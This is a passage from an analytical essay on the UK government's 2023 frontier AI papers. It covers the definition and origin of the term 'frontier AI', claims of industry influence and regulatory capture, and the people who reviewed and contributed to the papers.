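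Defining frontier AI by comparison with the best models of the day causes a different problem. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people worried about extreme risks, points out that models behind the frontier may also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that more people will have access to them. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers may stop counting as frontier AI when a rival company releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous. GO-Science partly allowed for this by warning that open-source models would improve behind the frontier and pose different problems for regulators.

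GO-Science also used the term inconsistently. It wrote that frontier AI already included the large models of October 2023, but then wrote in paragraph 26 of Annex A that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". The definition covered models that matched the best ones available, so the best models of 2023 already met it. This inconsistency partly excuses journalists who thought the term meant only future systems.

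### Where the term came from

On 16 October, when the government published the agenda for the summit's opening day, Jack Stilgoe of University College London complained that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI".

*Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traces the phrase further back. China Daily used it in a March 2018 report on plans by China's science minister, and Chinese researchers used it in 2019 in articles about medicine and finance. In these examples it meant little more than "advanced". OpenAI probably did not coin the phrase, but AI companies helped give it the meaning it had by late 2023.

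Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, published a paper on regulating frontier AI in July 2023. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The British government used the term "frontier AI" in September, when it renamed its AI taskforce, and in October, when it published the papers.

| Source, all in 2023 | What makes a model "frontier" |
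|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors, July | It could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety |
| Frontier Model Forum, July | It exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models |
| British taskforce, September | It could have abilities that severely threaten public safety and global security |
| The government's papers, October | It can do many kinds of task, and matches or exceeds the best models of the day |

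The October definition is the least loaded. The September one made danger part of what "frontier AI" meant, so if the government had kept it, a paper on whether such systems were dangerous would have been close to circular. The October definition was based on what the systems could do, so DSIT and GO-Science had to argue separately that they were dangerous.

Some critics, such as Helfrich (2024) in *The harms of terminology*, have urged people to reject the term altogether. Ritchie and colleagues cite her for the concern that regulating frontier AI would focus effort on speculative national security risks, and another writer for the concern that it would centralise power. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) attacks the metaphor. It argues that the idea of a frontier gave people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation" in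 American history, and that it could do the same for AI companies.

The word "frontier" probably affects how people feel about AI, but it is hard to say how. According to the guide to terminology, one person associated it with colonialism, while it seemed to appeal to politicians in Washington. It would be very difficult to show that the word made a British official worry more about extinction or less about copyright.

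The effect on law is easier to see. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology, argues that definitions can strongly influence how enforceable legal rules are. The British definition doesn't include a test for deciding which models match the best ones. The European Union initially set its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25 computing operations used in training. That measure is crude, but a company can work out whether its model meets it. A vaguer definition is workable in a discussion paper but not in a law.

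### Why start with the most advanced models?

New abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, and DSIT reported that users often discover them only after release. A government that wants early warning of new AI abilities should therefore study these models first. The AI models that broke into real organisations' computers in 2026 were mostly recent products of leading companies, which fits this argument.

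Focusing on frontier AI also has a practical advantage. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the computing power used to train the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. Only a few companies could keep up, so a government could regulate them and leave everyone else alone. A small business selling invoice-sorting software, for example, would not have to prove that its product could not help terrorists.

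Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still thinks the term is useful, because these models' abilities are powerful and unpredictable. He calls computing power a workable stand-in for capability but wants definitions to change as the technology does. He also thinks good regulation has to manage risks from AI behind the frontier.

These reasons justify writing a paper about frontier AI, and the government stated that focus in its titles. But the same reasons don't help a government decide how much effort to put into frontier AI rather than the older systems Zucker worried about.

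### The charge of company influence

Cook, who was mainly criticising Sunak's speech, said it was "clear to see the influence of private companies on the government's messaging". Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh expected the new AI Safety Institute to concentrate on narrow national security threats, probably in close collaboration with "dominant corporate players", while a handful of billionaires controlled most of the world's AI. Neither pointed to a passage in the papers that a company had influenced.

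On 14 September, six weeks before the papers appeared, Politico published an article by Clarke (2023) about the people around Sunak, headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to end in disaster. This charge differs from Cook's, because a doomer may want to stop a company that Cook thinks is in control.

Byline Times (2023) made both charges about Paul Christiano, who had commented on a draft of the discussion paper. He worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017, while he was there, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave OpenAI $30 million. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which was one of the government's technical partners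 for the summit. DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

These connections are a good reason to ask for a declaration of interests, but DSIT published none in the paper and listed the reviewers by name only. However, the connections do not show that Christiano's comments were wrong or that DSIT followed them. It is also unclear which way a stake in OpenAI would bias a reviewer, because talk of danger can make a company's products sound impressive but can also lead to restrictions on them.

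*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, concerns Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Clifford was on sabbatical from his company, Entrepreneur First, which had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. These ties are a fair concern about the summit, where officials had to decide which companies to invite. They have less to do with the papers, because neither DSIT nor GO-Science lists Clifford among its reviewers or contributors.

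The best evidence of company influence on the government's agenda comes from a history by Ritchie and colleagues. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, discussed the severity of existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one the next month. Ritchie and colleagues wrote the history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one of them, Anderljung, led the July 2023 paper on frontier AI. So they are not neutral about the term, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the companies' part in the summit.

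A House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI in 2018, before the companies suggested such a meeting. The committee had been fairly dismissive of superintelligence, so the companies may have influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to hold it.

### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The argument about AI is that companies warn that their future products may be extremely dangerous, ministers who know little about the technology ask them for help, and the companies then have a say in what counts as a danger and what the rules should be. Scott (2026) made this argument about Pacing the Frontier, an open letter calling for government-backed management of frontier AI. He thought such a scheme could make the companies "indispensable to defining the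 dangers" and to writing the rules, without any secret agreement.

People who make this argument often disagree about what the companies want. Some think the companies want strict rules that would be too expensive for new rivals to follow. Others think the companies want no rules at all, and talk about the distant future so that governments leave their present business alone. Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford was closer to the second view. He told the Science Media Centre that the business models behind frontier AI "should not be given a free pass", because they might depend on the theft of intellectual property and on breaches of privacy law.

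By December 2026, Britain still did not have the strict rules that the companies might have wanted in order to keep out rivals. If they wanted to avoid rules instead, they had largely succeeded. But Sunak also wanted economic growth and had his own reasons not to legislate, so the lack of a law does not show that the companies persuaded him.

A company that profits from a warning may still be telling the truth. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. Their agreement with the companies is hard to attribute to business motives, though it doesn't prove that the warnings are right.

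Labour's experience in government suggests that companies with enough bargaining power can influence policy without needing to comment on a draft report. The party had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. After it won the 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke of dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation". He called for humility and statecraft. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing investment may be one reason the promised law did not come quickly.

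Academics have since disagreed about what the summit achieved. In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the talk of a turning point in history with the results, which were mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. They think questions about testing took attention from the more basic question of who decides how companies develop AI and who benefits. They would treat AI as a public utility under democratic control. Ciaran Martin is more favourable in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He found the agreements relatively thin on detail but thought the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety".

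Leslie and colleagues have a good point about power, but it applies more to the summit and to AI policy in general than to the papers. DSIT had written in the discussion paper that competition could lead companies to neglect safety and that a few of them might gain too much power. It would be unlikely to publish these concerns if it were writing on behalf of the industry.

### Who commented on the discussion paper?

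The table gives the reviewers' main posts in October 2023.

| Reviewer | Main post |
|---|---|
| Alexander Babuta | Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center |
| Sara Hooker | Cohere, an AI company |
| William Isaac | Google DeepMind |
| John McDermid | University of York |
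| Arvind Narayanan | Princeton University |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models |

Three of the eight experts worked for AI companies. Two others, Bengio and Christiano, were involved with the government's own Frontier AI Taskforce, so they were not entirely outside reviewers. But Narayanan was well known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, and Isaac and Solaiman had both worked on its social effects, which suggests that the government did not set out to pick a panel of people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe.

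The panel's influence is unknown because the UK government did not publish the reviewers' comments or explain which ones it had accepted. It wrote that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration", so their participation does not show that Bengio endorsed the section on loss of control or that it satisfied Narayanan, a sceptic.

Ritchie and colleagues list Hooker's later work, from 2024, among contributions to the debate about which models should count as frontier AI.

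### Who contributed to Annex A?

GO-Science thanked 50 people by name in Annex A. The next table counts everyone once and puts anyone with a company post under companies.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 7 | 14% |
| Other companies | 8 | 16% |
| Universities and the Alan Turing Institute | 28 | 56% |
| Public bodies and the OECD | 5 | 10% |
| Other organisations | 2 | 4% |

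Of the other companies, Microsoft had two people, and Anthropic, Cohere, Conjecture, IBM, OpenAI and Stability AI had one each. Three of the 15 people from companies also had university posts. Counting those three as academics would reduce the companies' share from 30 to 24 per cent.

Google DeepMind had seven people on the list, more than any university. The University of Edinburgh came next with five. Google DeepMind's seven included Hassabis, its chief executive, and two people who worked on policy. Seven is a lot for one company, though it is based in London and was easy for British officials to reach.

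GO-Science also had a good reason to talk to the developers. It wrote in Annex A that people inside these companies might know more about when the next models would arrive and what those models could do.

There are signs that GO-Science treated the experts' opinions with enough suspicion. It warned that many of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent "have a commercial interest" in frontier AI, and that independent experts generally could not see how the models worked. It reported that several people at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, but that other experts did not consider it possible at all. It also suggested that concentrating on AGI might be unproductive, although some of these companies had made it their goal.

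Counting the contributors doesn't show how much influence each one had. Hassabis may have spoken to officials for an hour or sent a two-line email, and GO-Science did not attribute opinions to particular contributors. Like DSIT, it wrote that its paper did not necessarily reflect contributors' views.

Some contributors' public statements are more informative. Stilgoe, who was on the list, wrote nine days before publication that the risks on the summit's agenda were "mostly imaginary". The list also included two other critics of speculation about future risks, Ben Brooks of Stability AI and Lionel Tarassenko. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, co-wrote Leslie and colleagues' paper about power. On the other side of the debate, Connor Leahy's company, Conjecture, helped to produce Miotti's proposal to cap the size of AI systems.

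GO-Science clearly consulted people who disagreed with one another. Being listed as a contributor was little evidence of endorsement, since Stilgoe contributed and still thought that industry had set the agenda.

### Who was missing?

Maria Liakata, another contributor, told the Science Media Centre that she was concerned about "involving a diverse set of experts", especially academics in language technology and social science. Sanjay Modgil of King's College London wanted philosophers and social scientists, as well as technologists, to advise on AI safety. Annex A includes a wider range of fields than their comments might suggest, as at least six of the 50 worked in law, economics, philosophy or the social sciences.

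The list had a larger gap outside universities. Nobody on it represented a trade union, a civil liberties group, a consumer organisation, or artists whose work companies had used to train models. Meta was also missing, although its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was one of the best-known people to reject the idea that AI poses an existential threat.

GO-Science also thanked officials from 18 government departments and public bodies, including the intelligence agency GCHQ, the tax authority and the Food Standards Agency. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and runs job centres, was not among them. Its officials would have been useful on job losses caused by AI and on algorithms that look for benefit fraud.

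The definition explains why the papers leave out software that dismisses workers or predicts crime, but not why they have so little on energy use and copyright. Training the largest models uses a lot of electricity, and developers have trained them on other people's writing and pictures, so both problems apply to frontier AI however it is defined.

These two omissions fit the charge of company influence better than anything else in the papers. Both concern what companies do to build a model, and dealing with either could cost them a lot of money. But DSIT was writing about what models can do and how people might misuse them, and that focus could explain the omissions without any industry pressure. GO-Science did mention both problems briefly in Annex A, the paper for which it consulted seven people from Google DeepMind.
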